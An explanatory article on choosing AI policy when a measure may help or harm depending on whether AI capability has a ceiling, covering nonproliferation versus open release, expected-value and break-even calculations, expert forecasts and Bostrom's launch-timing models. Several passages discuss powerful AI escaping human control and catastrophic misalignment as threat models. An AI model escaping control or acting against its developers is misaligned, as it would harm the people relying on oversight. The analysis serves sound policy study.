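# Decision methods for AI strategy when an intervention may help or harm

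## How a limit on AI capability can turn a helpful policy into a harmful one

Decision methods for AI strategy are rules for choosing between policies on artificial intelligence while nobody knows how far the technology will go. Governments and AI companies already face such choices, including whether the law should limit who may build the most powerful systems and whether developers should publish their models for anyone to run. For some of the best-known proposals, both the size of the effect and whether it would be good or bad are uncertain, because a measure that protects people if AI goes far beyond human ability may hurt them if AI levels off. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have several rules for such cases, which sometimes lead to different choices.

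The *sign* of an intervention is positive if its overall effect is better than doing nothing, and negative if it is worse. If a town knows that a flood wall will save houses, but not whether it will save ten or a hundred, it can build the wall and debate how much to spend. But if the wall might send water into a more crowded district, a longer wall could make the flood worse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that the consequences of AI policy choices, including inaction, are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

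Encryption is an earlier case. In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how American officials tried to keep encryption software away from criminals. The officials imposed export controls, proposed backdoors that would let the government read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and e-commerce possible. The danger was real, but the officials misjudged the technology's other uses, and their policy would have considerably reduced the security it was meant to increase.

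### Two meanings of a ceiling

A *capability ceiling* is the highest level that AI can reach. The term can refer to a limit on ability, such as how well a system can prove theorems, write software or make plans, or to a limit on the power that ability brings. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A system can have great ability and still be limited in power. For example, a system that designs drugs better than anyone else still has to wait for the trial results.

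People who expect AI to pass both limits hold what Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the superintelligence perspective. He breaks it into three claims, which are (1) that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, (2) that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and (3) that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. A person could accept the second claim, which is about ability, and reject the third, which is about power.

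Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they dispute the step from capability to power. In their account, disaster requires two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and systems with enough power escape human control. Believers in superintelligence see little hope of preventing the first step, so they work on the second through alignment, the attempt to make even very powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, using audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what each system can access. They also expect AI to advance more slowly even without deliberate restrictions, because much of what organisations know is unwritten and societies will not allow rapid experiments on people or economies. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to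 show up in productivity figures.

Although they accept that capability will rise, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argue that chance plays so large a part in both that people already perform near the limit of what is possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic's reply, takes these predictions as evidence that the two do not really believe in unlimited capability. According to the critic, language models had already passed the median public forecaster, and the Forecasting Research Institute's straight-line extrapolation had them level with humans by mid-2027.

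The critic also argues that ability can lead to power. Clever people are not always powerful, the critic grants, but powerful people hire clever ones, and a computer with a goal could hire both people and other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with the help of AI. The critic considers this true only by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. The human in the pair can also stop contributing. The critic dates this to around 2013 in chess, yet Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together beat the strongest computer alone. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the chess result to speed, which matters in few other fields. The critic's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where human methods stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI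 system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is good evidence about ability but weaker evidence that power follows, because a laboratory still has to turn a predicted structure into something that works in a patient.

In a *bounded world*, AI levels off near or modestly above expert human level, either in what it can do or in the power it gains from doing it. In an *unbounded world*, AI goes far beyond that level. When choosing a policy, either kind of limit may be enough to treat the world as bounded.

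By late 2026 AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests, and it had become hard to argue that their ability had a low ceiling. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies as correct a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The mathematician Levent Alpöge developed the proof with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Fields medallist James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands it. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, quoted at length in Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), concludes that intelligence no longer holds AI back and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor expect much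 the same frictions to last for decades. A proof needs no laboratory and nobody's permission, so the result is far better evidence about AI's ability than about its power. People still disagree about how high the ceiling on ability is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, describes uneven systems that still make basic errors in multi-step projects, and Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) makes the sceptic's case against runaway self-improvement. In *AI #195*, a newsletter of November 2026, Zvi thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

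### Defences that work against each other

Part IV of *AI as Normal Technology* considers what governments should do while this remains unsettled. Nonproliferation policies, named after their nuclear counterparts, limit how many actors have powerful AI. They include licences to build or distribute models, export controls on hardware, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such limits look appealing and possibly necessary if AI is on its way to superintelligence, because a government can monitor a handful of developers.

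If AI is more like electricity or the internet, the same limits do harm in several ways. They reduce competition, so many applications run on the same few models and share their flaws, much as worms in the 2000s could attack many computers because they all ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside the few permitted companies have the deep access that safety work requires. And a rule that makes models useless for finding software flaws stops defenders from using them to find and fix those flaws, while determined attackers train their own models.

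By contrast, open release helps in a bounded world because it gives defenders strong tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have for years been better than people at finding software vulnerabilities, and that these programs became core defensive tools even though anyone could download them, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They acknowledge that such transitions are not painless, since fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet. In an unbounded world, open release might free a system that nobody controls.

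Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the dilemma by rejecting nonproliferation and "cautiously" recommending open release and similar measures, with readiness to change course if AI's trajectory changes. They reject nonproliferation partly because they doubt it could be enforced, whether or not AI capability has a ceiling. The 2026 follow-up explains that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and other states can match the most advanced capabilities within months. To keep a lead longer than that, governments would have to control open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones. They would have to tighten these controls each time training became cheaper, and one technical breakthrough could still make them ineffective.

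Narayanan and Kapoor expect compromise, the usual policy response to a split like this, to fail because the two defences require opposite changes in how many people control powerful AI. Defending against a superintelligence calls for central control, while defending against people who use AI for terrorism, cyberattacks or the exploitation of others calls for keeping power dispersed, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. A licensing law that exempts open models would burden small developers and still allow the dangerous model to be released. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect the two camps to converge, because they differ in worldview and in what they accept as evidence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) returns to the difficulty of finding a middle ground, this time in discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

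The argument is strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's parameters. It is weaker where a policy can change over time. For example, a developer might hold a model back for some months while hospitals and power companies repair their systems, then release it. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2026 that evaluation before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Some measures avoid the dilemma altogether. Kapoor and Narayanan think transparency reduces risk whichever future arrives, and they call compromise on research funding healthy.

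### A small example

A toy example shows how to calculate the effects of a policy. Its numbers are invented, so only their pattern matters. A strategist has three options: *Restrict* limits who can build powerful AI, *Spread* releases it widely, and *Prepare* builds transparency, monitoring and defences. Each payoff measures how much better or worse the outcome is than if the strategist had done nothing.

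| Option | Bounded world | Unbounded world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict | −10 | +40 |
| Spread | +20 | −60 |
| Prepare | +5 | +15 |

Restrict and Spread both change sign between the columns, and the best option in either world is the worst in the other. Prepare is positive in both worlds, so it always beats doing nothing, and the strategist can rule out inaction whatever they believe about AI. None of the three remaining options can be ruled out this way, because in any pair, each does better than the other in one of the worlds. Prepare ranks between Restrict and Spread in both.

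With these numbers, a compromise can also go wrong. Suppose the strategist splits the available effort evenly between Restrict and Spread, and that effects scale with effort. The split is worth (−10 + 20) / 2 = +5 in the bounded world and (40 − 60) / 2 = −10 in the unbounded one. Prepare is worth +5 in the bounded world and +15 in the unbounded one, so a strategist who can choose Prepare has no reason to choose the even split.

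Whether a policy helps or harms depends on more than whether AI has a ceiling, and the two columns leave out these other factors. Biological weapons are the clearest example. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes them as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and one that requires only AI that lowers the skill needed to design and make a pathogen, not AI that acts on its own. A system no better than a good human expert might do that, so Spread could be harmful in the bounded world too. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must still obtain materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that screening at those points works whether or not AI helped. The +40 for Restrict is also open to challenge because it assumes that its limits hold. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about enforcement, Restrict might be negative in both columns, which would make it a bad policy whether or not AI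 has a ceiling.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The table does not show how likely each world is. Let *p* be the credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, that the world is unbounded. If *p* were well founded, the strategist would face a problem of *risk*, in which the odds are known but the outcome is not. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two ways to get such odds. A car insurer estimates them from the record of many similar accidents, and a poker player derives them from an exact model of the game. They distrust policy based on probabilities of AI catastrophe because AI offers neither a record of similar cases nor an exact model. A choice without such odds falls under *deep uncertainty*, in which the people who must choose have no probabilities that they can agree on or defend.

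The strategist in the example knows the options, the worlds and the payoffs, and lacks only *p*. Actual policymakers disagree about the payoffs too. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction prevents. Some payoffs also depend on moral views. A person who counts everyone who might ever live will assign a far greater loss to human extinction than a person who does not. It is also unclear how much weight to give a limit on freedom that reasonable people reject.

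Research can resolve some kinds of uncertainty. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. A forecast of a 10% risk of nuclear war within ten years is different because the outcome depends on decisions that people have yet to make. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI that acts disastrously against the intent of its developers or users, to the asteroid. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares it to nuclear war, since the result will depend on billions of choices about deployment and on what adversaries do. The capability ceiling probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. How capable AI can become seems to be a fact about the technology that researchers can discover, but how much power it gains depends partly on what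 people let it do, which no measurement taken beforehand will fully settle.

The rules for choosing differ mainly in how they deal with the missing *p*. To maximise expected value, a strategist estimates *p* and picks the option with the highest average payoff, weighting each outcome by its credence. Minimax regret needs no *p*. The strategist compares each option with the best one available in each world, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. A strategist who wants robustness looks for options that do acceptably well in every world under consideration. Reversibility favours actions that leave later choices open until more is known. Hedging means putting some effort into an action because it pays off where the others fail. Some philosophers hold that the reasons on each side can be so weighty, and so hard to balance, that no comparison between the options is justified.

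## Weighting each outcome by how likely it seems

To maximise expected value, a strategist needs a number for *p*, the credence that the world is unbounded. The credence that it is bounded is then 1 − *p*, and the formula for each option is:

Expected value = (1 − *p*) × payoff in the bounded world + *p* × payoff in the unbounded world

For Restrict, with payoffs of −10 and +40, the sum is −10(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, which simplifies to 50*p* − 10. The other two options work the same way.

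| Option | Expected value | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | 50*p* − 10 | −5 | +5 | +15 |
| Spread | 20 − 80*p* | +12 | −4 | −20 |
| Prepare | 5 + 10*p* | +6 | +8 | +10 |

Restrict beats doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.2, but it is the best choice only when *p* is above 3/8. Spread is best when *p* is below 1/6, and Prepare is best in between. At *p* = 0.3, for example, Restrict is worth +5 and Prepare +8. At *p* = 0.4, Restrict is worth +10 and Prepare +9, so a person can think that AI will probably level off and still favour Restrict.

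### The break-even credence

These cut-offs all come from one formula. Suppose a policy does harm *H* in the bounded world and brings benefit *B* in the unbounded one. Its expected value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*), the *break-even credence*. For Restrict, this is 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2.

The formula also works for comparing two options. Choosing Restrict over Prepare loses 15 in the bounded world and gains 25 in the unbounded one, so the break-even credence is 15/40, or 3/8. Choosing Prepare over Spread loses 15 and gains 75, so the break-even credence is 15/90, or 1/6. People who disagree about *p* can therefore agree on a policy if their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even credence. For example, someone who puts *p* at 0.5 and someone who puts it at 0.9 should both choose Restrict.

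An insurer can justify using averages because, over thousands of policies, the average is roughly what it will pay. That reason doesn't help much with advanced AI, which the world will meet only once. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a different justification in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain conditions of consistency chooses as if maximising expected value with a single set of credences. One condition implies that if you would prefer Prepare to inaction on learning that the world is bounded, and also on learning that it is unbounded, you should prefer it before you know which is true. Few people object to that, but more object to Savage's requirement that a person be able to rank every pair of options, however little they know about them. His theorem also doesn't determine what *p* should be, so someone who puts it at 0.01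 and someone who puts it at 0.9 can both be consistent.

### When the stakes outgrow the odds

The break-even credence falls as the stakes in the unbounded world rise. If Restrict brought a benefit of 4,000 there instead of 40, it would beat doing nothing at any credence above about 0.0025. With a benefit of 40 million, a credence of one in four million would be enough. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live could easily reach stakes that large, and the choice of policy would then depend on a probability too small to estimate.

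In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", a 2024 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise this worry and compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational however unlikely God is to exist, because disbelief risks an infinite loss. Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else. A strategist can avoid fanaticism by capping how much any outcome counts, or by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. With a cap, saving further lives eventually counts for almost nothing. A threshold could let the strategist ignore a large danger by dividing it into many scenarios, each too unlikely to count.

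Pascal's critics also pointed out that a different god might punish belief. Similarly, the enormous stakes in AI policy need not all favour restriction. Limits on who may build AI might, with tiny probability, help a government make its rule permanent. If the strategist counts that loss on the same scale, whether Restrict has a positive or negative expected value depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

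The comparison with Pascal is weaker if the probabilities are not tiny. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans by then. At 2%, a policy breaks even if its benefit when the danger is real is 49 times the loss it causes when the danger is not real. If the policy would actually prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, it could justify considerable losses at that ratio without any appeal to infinite value or unborn generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the arithmetic. They note that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would be enough to make governments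 consider stopping AI development, so they want to know how the 1% was estimated.

### What the forecasts measure

The best-known forecasts of AI are about dates, and they differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction,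 gave a median of 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster progress. Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this was mid-2028, down from late 2029 a few months earlier, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, down from early 2032. In a later update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. Its model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which one of the group's forecasters lowered to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

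Different definitions explain part of the gap of about twenty years, since an automated coder has to master only one of the non-physical occupations that the panel's AGI must master. The AI Futures Project also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Still, the panel's experts may be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

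Even an accurate date for AGI would not give the strategist *p*. The panel's AGI is roughly as good as a very good professional, which is compatible with a bounded world. One person might expect it in 2029 and think that progress will stop soon afterwards, while another expects it in 2070 and thinks that AI will then go far beyond us. A forecasting method can also leave out the possibility of a ceiling. In the simplest version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of programmers, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. This calculation assumes that the trend continues all the way to the milestone, so it cannot also be evidence that no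 ceiling lies in between.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), separates the question of when AI will reach human level from what might happen afterwards. It examines the second question and leaves open whether AI will plateau near human level or exceed what whole organisations of people can do. The researchers write that AI that improves AI could make growth accelerate, but that in finite systems some friction usually slows such growth, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point automated AI research would slow down. They add that when growth is this fast, small errors in the inputs become enormous errors in the forecast, so a median prediction may be of little use for making decisions.

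The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about the ceiling when it had panellists estimate how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. If levels 9 and 10 both count as an unbounded world, *p* is 0.35 and Prepare is the best option in the toy example. If only level 10 counts, *p* is 0.11 and Spread is best. But AI could be at level 8 in 2040 and keep rising, so allowing for later years would make *p* larger, and it has to rise only to 0.375 before Restrict becomes best. The same answers can therefore support any of the three options, depending on how the strategist converts them into *p*.

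Averaging also hides disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the institute's surveys, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Suppose one adviser puts *p* at 0.05 and another at 0.65. The first should recommend Spread and the second Restrict. If the strategist trusts them equally and averages their figures, *p* is 0.35 and the best option is Prepare, which neither adviser would have chosen. Averaging is a reasonable way to use two opinions, but the strategist could not defend the result by saying the advisers recommended it. Some philosophers would keep the whole range of credences instead of averaging them.

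AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also argues directly about the ceiling. The group accepts that performance on some tasks has a limit, but sees no reason for that limit to lie at the human level. The fastest person runs at about 25 miles per hour, but much higher speeds are possible. Evolution did not select people for accurate forecasts of elections, and the best human forecasting has improved within living memory. This argument gives a good reason to doubt a low ceiling on ability. For power, the group relies on a different claim, that the boldest users of AI will set the pace of adoption, rather than cautious ones such as hospitals. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI early and then use it to remove other obstacles. Neither argument gives a value for *p*.

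### Probabilities without a record or a model

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay gives the full argument for their objection that AI offers neither a record of similar cases nor an exact model. A useful record needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, though they admit that none is perfect. Using different accident records might change an insurer's estimate for a driver by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction through AI more unusual still. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these comparisons shows whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal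 writes that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

When an event has no recorded precedent, a model can sometimes be used to estimate its probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one would occur. For AI, some researchers have used the number of calculations the brain performs to estimate how much computing power human-level intelligence requires. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind such estimates far weaker than those behind the asteroid model. The estimates also don't cover whether people would keep control of the AI.

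That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 75th-percentile AI expert and the 25th-percentile superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. If a policy had a break-even credence of 1%, the median AI expert would still adopt it and the median superforecaster would still reject it.

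A thought experiment in the essay shows why track records are a poor guide to which forecasters to trust on rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. An observer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling from their scores which forecaster is better under one common scoring method, and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real forecasters exaggerate in this way, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it.

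They do accept forecasts of milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy, because these occur often enough for forecasters to build up a record. A person's view about the capability ceiling can be tested only in part. Each milestone AI passes rules out every ceiling below that point, but no test result can show that progress has stopped for good.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They do not object to companies and other private decision makers using the same forecasts. So the argument is strongest against a law that limits who may build AI, and much weaker against a charity deciding which research to fund.

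### Acting without an agreed number

The AI Futures Project's reply concentrates on *speculative risk*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's term for a danger, such as catastrophic misalignment, that research might show to be zero. It objects that forecasts of nuclear war, which the essay does not class as speculative, depend just as much on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case, but calls this a difference of degree. The nuclear figures show that policymakers already plan around probabilities that nobody can derive from a historical record. But the difficulty remains for AI extinction, where the spread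 of estimates is at least ten times wider still.

The AI Futures Project's second objection is that ignoring speculative risks leads to disaster. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other relied on how rarely pandemics happen and thought the extrapolation involved too many unproven assumptions. The group concludes that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety. COVID is a convenient example, which the group partly admits by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. Epidemiologists also had case counts and a theory of contagion, and nobody has comparable evidence about how capable AI can become. The conclusion is sound without the example, but it does not fairly describe Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject limits on AI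 development but want governments to build defences against AI risks.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at Metaculus, answers the 2024 essay more directly. It defends numerical forecasts partly because they let the public see who is consistently right about AI progress. A forecaster who only says that something "might happen" can never be wrong. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of milestones, but it does not solve the problem of the rarest dangers.

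Another reply is that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. With the payoffs in the toy example, a strategist who chooses Prepare is acting as if *p* were between 1/6 and 3/8, and one who prefers doing nothing to Restrict is acting as if *p* were below 0.2. If every choice implies a credence, it seems better to state it and let others criticise it.

This reply is correct for anyone whose choices satisfy Savage's conditions. Someone who follows another rule, such as minimax regret, may choose Prepare without any view about *p*. In that case, the range from 1/6 to 3/8 is only an observer's description of the choice. The implied credence also depends on the payoffs. Someone who doubts that Restrict can be enforced, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could reject it even while certain that the world is unbounded.

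Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the 2024 essay replied that, given the uncertainty, policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. In the toy example, Prepare passes both tests, Spread passes only the first, and Restrict passes only the second. A government that applies only the first test still takes a view of *p*, because it would approve Spread and reject Restrict however strong the evidence for an unbounded world became.

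### When any one actor can decide for everyone

So far we have assumed that one strategist makes the choice. In practice, several developers may be able to publish similar models, and a release by any one of them can't be undone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten well-meaning actors can each carry out a harmful act, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it good. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. With thirty actors, each with the same 10% chance of error, it is about 96%.

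The result depends on the most optimistic person in the group. Suppose ten developers' estimates of *p* average 0.4. At 0.4, Spread is worth −12, and most of them hold back. But one developer puts *p* at 0.15, calculates that Spread is worth +8, and releases the model. All ten have followed the expected-value rule correctly. The same problem can prevent good acts. If ten regulators must all approve a beneficial release, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a harmful one, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%.

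One of the paper's remedies is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This works best when they disagree because they have seen different facts. The 2022 tournament suggests that it will help less when people have different worldviews. Competing companies also may not want to reveal what their models can do.

An actor who cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. The same reasoning applies to a developer considering a release. The developer's decision matters only if the other nine hold back, which they will do only if they think the release is harmful. Suppose that good and harmful releases are equally common and that everyone misjudges each kind 10% of the time. If one developer favours a release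 and nine oppose it, the odds are about 43 million to one that the release is harmful.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest deferring to the group, for example by voting or leaving the decision to a shared institution. If the ten actors vote and a release needs six votes, the chance of a harmful release falls from 65% to about one in 7,000.

Both figures hold only if developers make their mistakes independently. Developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so they may well be wrong together. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% with or without a vote. Deference also overrules a minority that happens to be right, and it restrains only those who agree to defer. A developer who cares more about profit than about the harm has not misjudged anything, and so has no reason to change course when the others disagree. A licensing law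 could bind every developer within one country, but other countries could still allow the release.

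## Calculating when the gamble on advanced AI is worth taking

The toy example uses invented payoffs. Two papers try to use more realistic values to calculate a break-even risk, which is the largest risk of human extinction people should accept in return for what advanced AI could give them. Neither paper estimates the actual risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures the benefit in years of life, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) measures it mainly as economic growth. Both break-even risks change greatly if AI can do only a modest amount of good.

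### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some opponents of advanced AI compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He takes what philosophers call a *person-affecting* stance, counting only the interests of people alive now. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills them, not because it prevents future generations.

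In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without advanced AI. With it, AI-designed medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person's life expectancy at launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

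The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. The general formula for the acceptable risk is 1 − 40/*L*, where *L* is life expectancy after a successful launch. Bostrom also tries an *L* of 60, for a world in which ageing remains untreated, and the acceptable risk drops to 33%. If AI added a single year, the acceptable risk would be 2.4%. That lies between the risk estimates of the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, so the two would disagree about whether to launch. Better quality of life can compensate for a lower *L*. If life after the launch is twice as good, the acceptable risk with an *L* of 60 doubles to 67%.

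### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *R* and falls continuously at a rate *s*. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, for example, *s* is about 0.105. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

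Best wait = (1/*s*) × ln[*R*(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. In the table below, the 1,400-year rows are the paper's results. The 60-year rows apply the same formula with the lower life expectancy, a calculation that isn't in the paper.

| Yearly cut in risk | Life expectancy after launch | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
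|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,400 years | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| None | 60 years | Now | Now | Never | Never |
| 1% | 1,400 years | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 60 years | Now | Now | 74 years | 121 years |
| 10% | 1,400 years | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 60 years | Now | 10.8 years | 19.5 years | 24.0 years |
| 50% | 1,400 years | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
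| 50% | 60 years | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 5.4 years | 6.1 years |

Capping the gain from a successful launch at 60 years of life instead of 1,400 favours delay. With 1,400 years to gain, someone who dies during the wait loses almost as much as someone killed by the launch. The cap makes the improvement they miss much smaller, but a failed launch still takes the rest of a person's life. At a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the cap lengthens the wait from eight months to almost eleven years. If a successful launch added only one year of life, even a 1% risk would justify waiting about seven years.

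The rate of safety progress matters just as much, but the best delay doesn't steadily rise or fall with it. At a 50% risk and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the best choice is to launch at once if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if the cut is 10% a year, and wait 3.9 years if it is 50%. The wait is longest at the middle rate because very slow progress makes waiting pointless, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Nobody has measured this rate, so someone who thinks safety research is going badly can't tell from that alone whether to favour a longer delay.

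Bostrom next adds a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. Discounting therefore works much like a cap. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after AI is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.

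With 10% yearly safety progress and the same discount rate, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above about 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good. Above that level, another year of safety work improves people's chance of reaching that future by more than a year of deaths and discounting takes away. If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, Bostrom finds that most waits become slightly longer.

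### Build quickly, then pause

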